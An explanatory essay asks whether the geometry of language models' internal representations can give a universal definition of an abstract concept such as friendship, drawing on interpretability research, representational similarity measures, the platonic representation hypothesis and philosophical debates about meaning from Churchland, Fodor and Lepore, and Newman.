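# Can the geometry of learned representations give a universal definition of an abstract concept?

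## What the question asks and what its terms mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using example data. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. Between input and output, it computes many lists of numbers. Researchers call such a list an activation vector, or the model's representation of the input, and treat it as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Inputs with related meanings tend to be close together in this representation space. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* gives the example of "dog", whose vector is near those for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from that for "molasses".

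That regularity raises the question of whether an abstract concept such as friendship could have one mathematical definition that holds in every model. Suppose a researcher could specify where friendship lies in one model relative to concepts such as kinship, rivalry and trust. A second model, with different training data and a different architecture (the layout of its layers and connections), might have the same arrangement, a similar one or an unrelated one. If the arrangement did recur, friendship would have a definition that did not depend on any particular model.

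Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, have a practical reason to want a universal definition. According to *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), researchers usually find a direction for refusal or truthfulness inside one model, mostly with labelled examples, and start from scratch for the next, so a finding about one network is no evidence about another. The hope that findings will carry over goes back at least to *Zoom In*, an early essay in the field, which claims that analogous features (the properties that parts of a network respond to) and circuits (features linked by the network's connections) form across models and tasks. If the strongest version of that claim is true, researchers could catalogue features across models in a "periodic table", an image repeated in *In-context Learning and Induction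 Heads* (2022). *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) warns that if the claim is false, researchers who study small or single models may be wasting a good deal of effort. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, still lists universality among the field's open problems.

### From text to activation vectors

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. What follows is a running sum, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. The model keeps one vector at every token position, and each layer adds two more vectors to it. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and the other from a feed-forward block, which works on that position alone. In the notation of *A Geometric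 Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{FFN}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and feed-forward. After the last layer the model normalises the vector, multiplies it by a matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

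If "friendship" is a single token in the sentence "Their friendship survived the war", it has the same starting vector as in every other sentence. By the middle layers, the vector at that position also contains information from "Their", but none from "survived the war", because in a model that predicts the next token, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. A model with 32 layers has 33 vectors at that position, including the starting vector, and all but the starting vector would generally change if the preceding words were different.

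Before comparing two models, we have to decide which of these vectors represents friendship. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) presents the word alone, as if a user had typed it, and takes the vectors at the word's tokens in a chosen layer. It averages them if there are several, then subtracts a baseline vector so that what remains is specific to the word. Earlier work put the word into the request "Tell me about" and used the vector at the last token of the prompt. Both methods are reasonable, but they generally give different vectors for the same word in the same model.

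### Points, directions and regions

The simplest proposal treats a concept as a point, the vector that such a recipe returns, but that vector changes with context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) collected the vectors of 40 concept words in 100 Wikipedia passages each, and they describe each concept as the resulting cloud of points. They also measured how the vectors of about 1,000 words shifted when the prompt changed from a neutral one to one that stressed, for example, feelings or typical situations. The shifts had no common direction, and the strongest single direction accounted for between 7 and 15 per cent of their variance. Abstract words shifted in more varied directions than concrete ones, which weakens the case for defining an abstract concept such as friendship as a single vector.

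A direction is the difference between two points, or between two averages. To find the direction for validity in arguments, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) takes the average activation vector over the arguments that the model labels valid and subtracts the average over those that it labels invalid:

$$v_{\mathrm{concept}} = \mu_{\mathrm{positive}} - \mu_{\mathrm{negative}}.$$

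One could compute a vector for friendship by subtracting the average representation of passages about strangers from the average for passages about friends. Subtracting the average for passages about enemies instead would probably give a vector that points in a different direction. A concept vector of this kind therefore depends on the contrast as well as the concept, and a definition would have to specify both.

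A region is a set of points, all of which count as instances of the concept. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built a theory of concepts on regions in spaces where closer points are more similar. Researchers have since looked at more specific shapes in neural networks. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) allows a concept with a continuous range of values to appear as a curve, a loop or a bent sheet. It mentions emotion as a candidate, provided there is first a mathematical model of emotion, such as one scale for pleasantness and another for intensity. Most of the work is on easier cases. The six concepts in *MAxBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding such shapes, are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years.

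Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that the form of a representation is separate from its universality, meaning whether it recurs across models, though discussions often conflate the two. For example, friendship might be a clean direction in every model but relate differently to kinship in each. It might also be an irregular cloud of points with the same neighbouring concepts in every model.

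### Four readings of "the same in two models"

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines two representations as "the same" if some transformation from a stated class turns one into the other. Allowing a wider class of transformations weakens the claim that two models match.

An invented example with three concepts in a plane shows the differences. Model A places friendship at (1, 0), kinship at (0, 1) and rivalry at (−1, 0). Model B rotates these points by 90 degrees about the origin and doubles their distance from it. Model C multiplies the first coordinate of each point in A by 3, and model D multiplies it by 1/4. Both leave the second coordinate unchanged.

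| Model | Friendship | Kinship | Rivalry | Friendship to kinship | Friendship to rivalry | Kinship to rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | √2 | 2 | √2 |
| B | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | 2√2 | 4 | 2√2 |
| C | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) | √10 | 6 | √10 |
| D | (¼, 0) | (0, 1) | (−¼, 0) | about 1.03 | ½ | about 1.03 |

The strictest reading requires the same coordinates. No two of these models meet that requirement, and trained networks almost never will either. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so reordering them along with their connections changes the order of the coordinates but leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. Two layers may also have different numbers of neurons. Coordinates do carry over in special cases. Klabunde and colleagues mention word vectors whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark".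 Yao and Feucht (2024), in *Universality*, discuss "Rosetta neurons", single neurons in different vision models that respond to the same patterns. They distinguish this from the much more common finding that the similarities between inputs follow a similar pattern in two models.

A looser reading treats representations as the same if they differ only by rotation, reflection and a uniform change of scale. Models A and B are then the same, because every distance in B is twice the corresponding distance in A, so all angles and ratios of distances match. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is the right standard for neural networks. One of its arguments is that if the starting weights have no preferred direction, as with the usual random draws, a fixed rotation of the activations does not change the distribution of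 possible training runs. Stretching the activations along one axis does change it, because gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training) moves faster along directions in which the data vary more.

One can go further and permit any invertible linear map, meaning any combination of turning, stretching and shearing that another such map can undo. Now C and D match A as well. C matches even though its distances have changed from √2, 2, √2 to √10, 6, √10, and the ratio of the longest to the shortest has risen from about 1.41 to about 1.90, because tripling an axis is a linear operation that dividing by three reverses. Kornblith and colleagues give a decent argument for this tolerance before rejecting it. The next layer of a network multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights. If one applies a linear map to the activations and its inverse to those weights, the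 output does not change, so the map seems not to affect what the network does.

They object that the standard becomes uninformative when there are few inputs and many neurons. They prove that a similarity score which ignores all invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same value when the layer has at least as many neurons as the comparison has inputs. For example, a linear map can carry any two vectors in the plane that do not lie on one line to any other two such vectors, so friendship and kinship alone could not distinguish A from another model. If rivalry is added, the only fact about A that every linear map preserves is that rivalry is friendship with the sign reversed. Layers in current models have thousands of neurons, so a linear match on a few hundred concepts may not, by itself, be evidence of anything.

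The last reading compares only which concepts are neighbours, or the order of their distances from near to far, and ignores exact distances. Model C passes because friendship is still closer to kinship than to rivalry. Model D fails because rivalry has become friendship's nearest neighbour. But D is a linear image of A, so this reading is not simply a looser version of the linear one. A linear map can change which concepts are neighbours, while a curved distortion that no linear map reproduces can preserve them. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) base what they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis on neighbours. Their project page at EPFL, the Swiss university where they work, describes it as convergence "to shared local neighborhood relationships", even where the global geometry does not match.

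### The platonic representation hypothesis

The Aristotelian proposal is a reply to a bolder conjecture by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they conjecture that the representation spaces of neural networks are all approaching one "shared statistical model of reality", even when the networks have different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as text and images). This model would represent the joint distribution of the events in the world that produce the data. A photograph and its caption, for example, are two projections of one event. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know outside objects only from their shadows on a wall. The training data correspond to the shadows.

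Their definitions fit the looser readings of sameness. A representation is a function $f$ that assigns a vector to each input, and what characterises it is its kernel, the table of inner products between all pairs of inputs:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle.$$

Rotation does not change this table. Doubling multiplies every entry by four, a factor that a normalised score can cancel. In their experiments, though, Huh and colleagues compare models by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common. This measure fits the neighbours-only reading. Later papers have not made the target more definite. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", while *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) takes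 similarity to mean a shared local geometry or neighbourhood structure. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, told Quanta Magazine that half the research community calls the idea obvious and the other half calls it obviously wrong. Some of that split probably comes from people having different readings in mind.

The more serious gap for a definition of friendship is that the hypothesis concerns whole spaces of inputs. The score for two models is an average over all the inputs tested. In a comparison of 1,000 words, friendship contributes one thousandth of the total, so two models can score near 1 even if friendship has no neighbour in common between them. A low score also doesn't show that friendship in particular is represented differently in the two models.

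Huh and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts pose a difficulty. Their mathematical argument assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information in the underlying event, but they concede that no picture conveys a thought like "I believe in the freedom of speech". They call for "a more nuanced version" of the hypothesis to cover such cases. As a starting point, they suggest that the amount of information two models' inputs share and the capacity of each model limit how closely their representations can match.

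### What a universal definition would have to deliver

One can think of a universal definition as a rule that takes a model $M$ and returns a point, direction or region $C(M)$ in the model's representation space. The rule would have to meet four requirements: existence, uniqueness, invariance and content.

Existence means that the rule returns something for every model in its scope. That scope cannot include all models. Huh and colleagues expect that special-purpose systems, such as a predictor of protein structures, may share little with others, and there is no reason why such a network should contain a representation of friendship. The definition therefore has to state which models it covers, for instance those trained on a broad range of human writing.

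Uniqueness means that the rule returns exactly one object. This is hard to achieve if one defines a concept by its effects, for example by defining friendship as the direction that makes a model's text friendlier. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to its activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many distinct directions at a layer have equivalent effects on behaviour, because many changes to the activations do not affect the output. Adding any of those changes to a working steering vector gives another that works as well.

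Invariance means that a permitted transformation $T$ maps the object in one model to the object in another, so that $C(M') = T(C(M))$. The same $T$ must work for all concepts. If each concept could have its own $T$, the requirement would be worthless, because a rotation and a change of scale can map any nonzero vector to any other. The vector for friendship in one model would then match the vector for molasses in another. A single vector has no geometry that models could share, so the comparison has to be between its relations to other vectors in each model.

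Content means that the description fits friendship and nothing else. Model A fails this requirement even with exact distances. Reflecting it in the vertical axis swaps friendship and rivalry but leaves all three distances unchanged, so any description of friendship based on those distances also fits rivalry. Adding a fourth concept, trust, at (1, ½) can remove the ambiguity, because no two of the four concepts then have the same set of distances to the others. Friendship is then the member of the closest pair that lies farther from kinship. Kinship can also be identified by its distances, so the description doesn't need labels for the points.

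## Whether a place in a geometry can fix what a concept means

With trust added to the earlier example, distances were enough to pick out one of the four points. This does not show that the point means friendship. Philosophers were already arguing in the 1990s about whether such distances can determine meaning, in discussions of networks with only a few neurons.

### Churchland's state spaces and the problem of the axes

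The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a representation gets its meaning from its position in a network's space of possible activation patterns, and that the closer two representations lie, the more similar their meanings are. His example, which Fodor and Lepore (1999) discuss at length in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, is a space of faces. Each axis stands for a property that affects how alike faces look, such as the width of the nose, and each face occupies a region. Churchland drew three axes and guessed that the real number was at least twenty. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, take the view seriously partly because it explains why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

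The view also seemed to avoid an old difficulty. Anyone who claims that two people mean exactly the same thing by "friendship" has to say which of their beliefs about friendship are part of its meaning and which are just opinions about friends. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, among others, think there is no principled way to draw that line. If similarity of meaning is enough, nobody has to draw it, because two people can disagree on details and still place friendship in roughly the same spot.

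Fodor and Lepore replied that "the same spot" makes sense only within one space. Two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties, and deciding whether they do raises the problem of sameness of meaning again. In one of their examples, you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space for the concept of Nebraska then has an axis that mine lacks. The geometry doesn't determine how many such differences our concepts can have and still count as similar. It also doesn't determine how to weigh the axes we share if, for instance, you think that being well read matters more for engineers than for philosophers and I think the reverse.

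### Comparing distances instead of axes

Churchland answered in 1998 that one can ignore the axes and compare shapes. If the points in two spaces form the same figure, the figures are comparable even when one network has more neurons than the other. He relied on the work of Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who had turned the idea into a measurement. They present the same $m$ inputs to two networks and record the activation vectors $x_i$ and $y_i$ in the hidden layers, which lie between input and output. They then compute the distance between every pair of vectors within each network and correlate the two lists of $m(m-1)/2$ distances:

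$$s(X, Y) = \mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\big).$$

Shifting, rotating or reflecting a space does not change its distances, and a correlation is unaffected by differences of scale. It is also unaffected by some other differences, so models A and C in the earlier example get a perfect score of 1 even though no rotation and change of scale turns one into the other.

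Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple from measurements of reflected light. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compare to the sensory systems of different species.

| Input code | Input units | How it encodes a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Each of 12 light readings as a number from 0 to 1 |
| Binary | 96 | Each reading as eight binary digits |
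| Gaussian | 60 | Each reading as a bump of activity across five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The digits of the sample's number in a list sorted by colour |

For each code they trained five networks from different random starting weights, all with three hidden units. Correlations between networks with the same code were above 0.87. Correlations across the real, binary and Gaussian codes were above 0.8, and those between these codes and the sequential code were somewhat lower. In a second experiment they varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another when they shared a code.

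The agreement between the networks is partly unsurprising, because the real and Gaussian inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training. Only the sequential inputs were almost unrelated to the rest, so they are the fairest test of "different senses", and they produced the weakest agreement. In the second experiment the correlation between real and sequential networks fell to about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mainly to shorter training. Under the real code, the hidden layers had a correlation of only 0.232 with their inputs, so they were not just copying them. But every network learned from the same five colour labels, and training on labels pushes samples of one colour together whatever the input code, which may explain much of the correlation between networks.

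Fodor and Lepore instead objected that Churchland had answered the wrong question. They wanted to know how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, whereas Laakso and Cottrell showed how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. The axes of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties such as closeness to Guadalajara. Applying the result about brain states to concepts requires an argument that matching activations have matching contents, and Fodor and Lepore found none in Churchland's work.

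Fodor and Lepore also describe two concepts that match on every shared axis but are hardly similar. My concept of a rock is a position on three axes, for hardness, colour and weight. Yours has the same position on those three, but you also have an axis for animacy, and you think that rocks are livelier than turtles. This example works against Churchland if, as Fodor and Lepore read him, our concepts are similar whenever my space fits inside yours. It works less well against the distance measure, which uses all the axes at once. Your rock would lie closer to living things than mine does, so the correlation would fall. The request for an argument still stands, though, because a measure can respond to differences in belief without measuring meaning.

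Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity, even if someone could define it, is enough for a theory of meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead but does not make "Nixon is dead" true. A definition of friendship has the same problem, because a region that also included cordial business partnerships would be close to the right one and still count some colleagues as friends.

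### Mirror images and Newman's objection

Even if two networks agreed on every distance, comparing those distances would not reveal the mirror image in the three-concept example. Laakso and Cottrell's measure ignores reflections by design. This causes no problem for them because they know which input produced each point, so every point in both networks has a label. Without the labels, a network in which friendship and rivalry had traded places would get a perfect score.

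This resembles an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, describes Russell's view of physics as holding that all our empirical knowledge concerns structure alone, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things are like in themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that such knowledge would be almost empty. In logic, a relation is any collection of pairs, however arbitrary. If there are enough things, some relation among them always has the required pattern, so if we know only that such a relation exists, we know little more than how many things there are.

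For example, a cup, a key, a coin and a stamp can stand for friendship, kinship, rivalry and trust. We can define the "distance" between the cup and the key as the distance between friendship and kinship in model A, and do the same for the other five pairs. The four objects then have exactly the same structure as the four concepts. Newman's objection therefore applies more widely than the mirror-image objection, since a reflection causes trouble only for spaces that have a symmetry, whereas we can copy any structure onto any set of the right size.

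Newman's objection has little force when we compare two networks. The researcher chooses the relation in advance, usually the ordinary distance between activation vectors, and whether those distances agree is an empirical question. The objection returns when someone claims that a network's geometry matches the world. That claim must specify which relation among actual friendships and rivalries the distance between two vectors is supposed to match, because if any relation will do, a match is guaranteed. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, makes this point about language models. Structural correspondences are everywhere, so a theory that required nothing more would count any structure as a representation, with no definite content.

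### Rich spaces and anchors

One reply to the mirror problem is that it depends on having so few concepts. A real representation space holds many thousands, and it is very unlikely that swapping friendship and rivalry would leave every other distance the same. Lässig (2025) tested a version of this reply in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network has ten output neurons, one per digit, and each neuron has 50 incoming connection weights. Lässig shuffled the neurons and tested whether the similarities among their weights were enough to identify which digit each neuron stood for.

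The method is a search. Lässig calculated the cosine (a measure of how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction) for every pair of output neurons, and averaged the resulting tables over five networks whose neurons he had already identified. This gave a reference table $G_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a new network with table $G$, he tried all 3,628,800 orderings of ten neurons and kept the one that came closest to the reference:

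$$\hat\sigma = \arg\min_\sigma \lVert G_{\mathrm{ref}} - P_\sigma\, G\, P_\sigma^{\top}\rVert_F,$$

where $P_\sigma$ puts the neurons into the order $\sigma$ and the double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences.

With only two neurons, the result was exactly at chance, because the one similarity between them is the same in both directions. This is the smallest case of the friendship and rivalry problem. Accuracy relative to chance rose as he added neurons. With all ten, the search identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons (here 20 per cent of the hidden ones) at each training step. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing, although these networks classified digits almost equally well. A rich enough set of relations can therefore remove the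 ambiguity, but a network's good performance doesn't guarantee that its relations will do so. These were relations among weights in tiny classifiers, so there is no reason to expect the percentages to carry over to activation vectors in a language model.

The reply involves two concessions. The first is that the labels still come from outside. The search matches a neuron in the new network to the reference neuron for sevens, but Lässig could label that reference neuron only because he knew how he had trained the reference networks. He measures ambiguity as $H(I \mid R)$, the uncertainty about the interpretation $I$ that remains given the representation $R$, but he acknowledges that his experiments measure $H(I \mid R, C)$, where the context $C$ includes the fact that the network classifies digits. He thinks this limitation is practical rather than fundamental, because a separate classifier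 could tell from the output weights whether a network had learned digits or items of clothing, with 99.8 per cent accuracy for dropout networks. But that classifier also learned from labelled examples.

The second concession is to holism, the doctrine that what one concept means depends on all the others. When Lässig gave a trained decoder only the target neuron's similarities to the other nine, and hid the similarities among those nine, accuracy dropped substantially. A concept's position was informative only as part of the whole arrangement. Fodor and Lepore regard this dependence as fatal because no two people share all their other concepts. Laakso and Cottrell accept the dependence but consider it harmless, because one can measure how similar two arrangements are.

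The other reply is to fix a few labels by hand. The researcher takes the identity of a few concepts in each model as given, and uses these as anchors, locating every other concept by its distances to them. In a plane, distances to two anchors leave two candidates for a point, mirror images across the line through the anchors, and a third anchor off that line decides between them. Locating any point in $n$ dimensions takes $n + 1$ anchors in general position. A modern network could therefore need thousands of anchors, unless the concepts of interest lie in a subspace of much lower dimension.

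This rules out the mirror image, but it makes geometry only part of what fixes meaning. The anchors must mean something, and they can't all get their meanings from their distances to one another, or the whole arrangement would again be tied to nothing outside itself. Fodor and Lepore press this point against Churchland. They think he must say that the axes get their meaning from causal contact with the world. If the representation of red means red because red things cause it, they ask, why shouldn't the representation of a dog get its meaning from dogs in the same way, without any geometry?

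The concept of friendship seems more likely than that of a dog to depend on other concepts for its meaning, since one can't point at friendship as one can at a dog, and people usually explain it by mentioning trust, affection and loyalty. But causes may not fix as firmly as one would like the meanings of the concepts that anchor the others. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection generalises to every causal theory of perception. With a language model, the anchors will usually be words, whose meanings the researcher takes from the people who use them.

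### Agreement without content

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply this older debate to the platonic representation hypothesis. They accept the evidence that models organise information in similar ways, but deny that it establishes what the models represent. They rely mainly on Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose dogs cause a certain state in a system, and on a dark evening a horse causes it too. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in bad light", so the system made no mistake about the horse. A theory of content has to allow for error, and a record of correlations does not.

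Comparing two models does not settle which concept a region represents. Suppose both models place a story about a swindler who befriends a widow in the same region as stories about friendship. Both are wrong if the region represents friendship, and right if it represents the appearance of friendship. The distances are the same on either interpretation, so agreement among more models would not settle the question either.

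Landau and Keren look to function for what is missing. In one family of theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, so a state that has the function of indicating something else malfunctions when a horse triggers it at dusk. The philosopher Ruth Millikan held that such functions come from evolution, which would exclude language models. It would also exclude Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident and that has no history. In Nicholas Shea's more recent theory, a system can acquire functions by learning, through a record of success and failure that stabilises its behaviour, so a trained network could qualify. But someone would have to identify the internal state that carries the content, how it contributes to success on a task and which later parts of the network use it, and tables of similarities don't show any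 of these.

Williams asks for much the same from a different starting point. An example from neuroscience shows what would satisfy him. Rats have "place cells", each most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs this network while the rat is not moving through those places, and uses the resulting pattern of activity to find the shortest way to a goal. If so, the match between cells and places explains why the rat succeeds, and a worse match would mean worse routes.

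Researchers have found many matches between the geometry of language models' representations and the things represented, but less evidence that the models use those matches. Williams cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that similarities among colour words in several language models correspond, modestly but significantly, to similarities among the colours as people see them. The match could be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with something else, such as the way people write about colours, that would explain the models' behaviour more directly. The same doubt applies to friendship and kinship, whose closeness in a model might reflect real social life or only habits of writing. Williams still takes seriously the possibility that models trained only on text represent things outside text.

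If content depends on use, a universal definition needs more than a geometry. A program that recommends companions and one that detects fraud could have the same arrangement of points but use the region around friendship for different tasks. Landau and Keren even wonder whether it is coherent to assess content apart from any task.

They are less convincing when they cite the work of Gröger and colleagues as a practical illustration of the disjunction problem. That work concerns similarity scores that rise by chance as models grow, which a statistical correction can address. But if a horse looks like a dog at dusk, two models would make the same mistake every time, and no correction for chance would remove it.

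### Human scales, human instruments

Another objection is that models converge on a human description of the world, rather than on the model of reality that Huh and colleagues describe. Networks learn from records that people made. Cameras and microphones capture roughly what human eyes and ears can detect, and people choose what to photograph and write about. Text and images are therefore not independent evidence about the world, because the same species produced both with much the same interests. On this account, models represent friendship similarly because they have all learned from one civilisation's descriptions of it.

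More kinds of data would not obviously help. Satellite images and medical scans also come from instruments that someone designed, at a resolution someone chose, based on some theory of what was worth measuring. Physics does not clearly supply a single correct level of description either. The entropy of a gas depends on how finely one divides the possible arrangements of its particles, and the laws of motion do not determine that division. A description at one scale may also fail to turn smoothly into a description at another. For example, ray optics predicts infinite brightness where rays focus, while wave optics predicts fringes of finite brightness there. A learner that observed the world at another scale, through other instruments, might sort it into kinds that have no counterpart in ours.

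A realist, who thinks that concepts such as friendship pick out patterns that exist whether or not anyone describes them, can answer both objections. Landau and Keren leave room for the first answer. They note that one can read the platonic hypothesis modestly, as the claim that models approach a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, with no commitment about what that ultimately is. A universal definition would then pick out corresponding items in different models, and experiments could help to answer the further question of what those items mean. In the story of the swindler, a researcher could check whether the representation moves away from friendship once the fraud comes to light, and whether the model then describes the earlier warmth as false. If both happen, the model treats the first classification as a mistake, which is some evidence that the region represents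 friendship and not just its appearance. But the realist then has to concede that the geometry alone does not fix what the concept means.

The realist can answer the objection from scale by saying that the choice of instrument determines which facts a learner can detect, but not what those facts are. Once someone chooses how finely to divide the arrangements of a gas, the gas determines the entropy. Hot matter and radiation have very different constituents, yet in contact they reach the same temperature, whether or not anyone measures it. Friendship is a pattern at the human scale. The realist therefore gives up the idea that there is one correct list of reality's divisions, but can still claim that friendship is a real pattern that systems modeling human lives can find.

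I find that claim plausible, but agreement among today's models is poor evidence for it. The agreement could come from the nature of friendship or from the models having learned from the same descriptions of it.

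## Formal definitions of a concept in a model's representation space

Even without settling what a representation means, a researcher needs a rule for finding it. The main proposals identify a concept with a direction, a polytope, an overlap of half-spaces, a convex region or a list of similarities to reference points. All are geometric, but they differ in which changes to the space they remain valid under and in what they require from outside the model.

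Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers often leave these differences unstated. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions. Yao, Li and Liu regard it as a family of hypotheses because its supporters disagree, usually without noticing, about which changes to a space only change how it is described. They want researchers to state in every study which changes they permit, what kind of object they extract, how they compute it and what they claim about it.

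### Directions

The simplest candidate is the concept vector $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, here the average activation vector for passages about friends minus the average for passages about strangers. Suppose that every vector $h$ in the space now becomes $Ah + t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is a fixed shift. The shift cancels:

$$v' = (A\mu_+ + t) - (A\mu_- + t) = Av.$$

The rule therefore returns the corresponding direction in the new space for any $A$. Someone has to supply the two sets of passages, and so has to decide what friendship contrasts with.

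Rescaling a coordinate can, however, change the angle between two directions. In model A of the earlier example, with friendship at (1, 0), kinship at (0, 1) and rivalry at (−1, 0), the direction from kinship to friendship is (1, −1) and the direction from rivalry to kinship is (1, 1), so they are at right angles. Model C triples the first coordinate, so the same two directions become (3, −1) and (3, 1), which are about 37 degrees apart. In model D, which divides the first coordinate by four, the angle is about 152 degrees. The right angle in model A therefore depends on how the coordinates are scaled, and it does not show that the two contrasts are independent.

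A second kind of direction comes from a linear probe, a list of weights $w$ for which the sum $w^\top h$ predicts whether a concept is present. When $h$ becomes $Ah$, the predictions stay the same only if the weights become $A^{-\top}w$, the inverse transpose of $A$ applied to $w$. For example, the vector (1, 1) in model A becomes (3, 1) in model C if it is a difference between points, but (⅓, 1) if it is a probe, and these are 53 degrees apart. Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule for turning probes into differences that works under every invertible linear map is the one that sends every probe to zero. Any other rule requires first choosing an inner product, which sets a standard of length and angle. Researchers still often compare the two by cosine or use one in place of the other, since a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

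### Word pairs and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive an inner product from how the model chooses words. They take a concept to be anything about a text that one can change in isolation, such as its language or the sex of the person it describes. In the model's last step, each word $y$ in the vocabulary has a vector $\gamma(y)$, the text so far has a vector $\lambda(x)$, and

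$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big).$$

They specify a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The concept has a linear representation $\bar\gamma$ if the difference between the two word vectors is a positive multiple of $\bar\gamma$ for every pair. In practice the differences only roughly agree, so one averages them. The definition has a direct link to behaviour, because the formula above gives

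$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

One direction thus governs the model's choice within every pair.

The same formula shows why ordinary angles are unreliable here. Multiplying every word vector by $A$ and every text vector by $A^{-\top}$ can change the angles, but it leaves the products $\lambda^\top\gamma$, and therefore every probability, unchanged. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it has the same value for every such version of the space.

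Park, Choe and Veitch repair this by adding a requirement. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as language and sex do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one that makes all such pairs of concepts perpendicular. To compute it, they assume that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept reveals nothing about its value on a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for example, does not help one to guess whether it refers to a man. This leads to

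$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, a record of how widely they spread in each direction. When $A$ stretches the space, it stretches the spread as well. The covariance becomes $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top$, and the two changes cancel:

$$(Au)^\top\big(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top\big)^{-1}(Av) = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v.$$

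If the vocabulary contained only friendship, kinship and rivalry, the angle between the two directions would be 120 degrees in all three models, instead of 90 degrees in model A, 37 in model C and 152 in model D.

The causal inner product can erase differences in how close words are to each other, and this tiny vocabulary is the worst case. The three words form an equilateral triangle, as would any three words in a plane that do not lie on one line. In model A, friendship was closer to kinship than to rivalry, but under the causal inner product the two distances are equal. Real vocabularies have many more words than the space has dimensions, so some of these differences remain, but the problem is the one that Kornblith and colleagues found in similarity scores that are unaffected by any invertible linear map. The formula also involves a choice, because perpendicularity leaves one number free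 for each dimension of the space. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for setting these numbers, and they use the simplest values.

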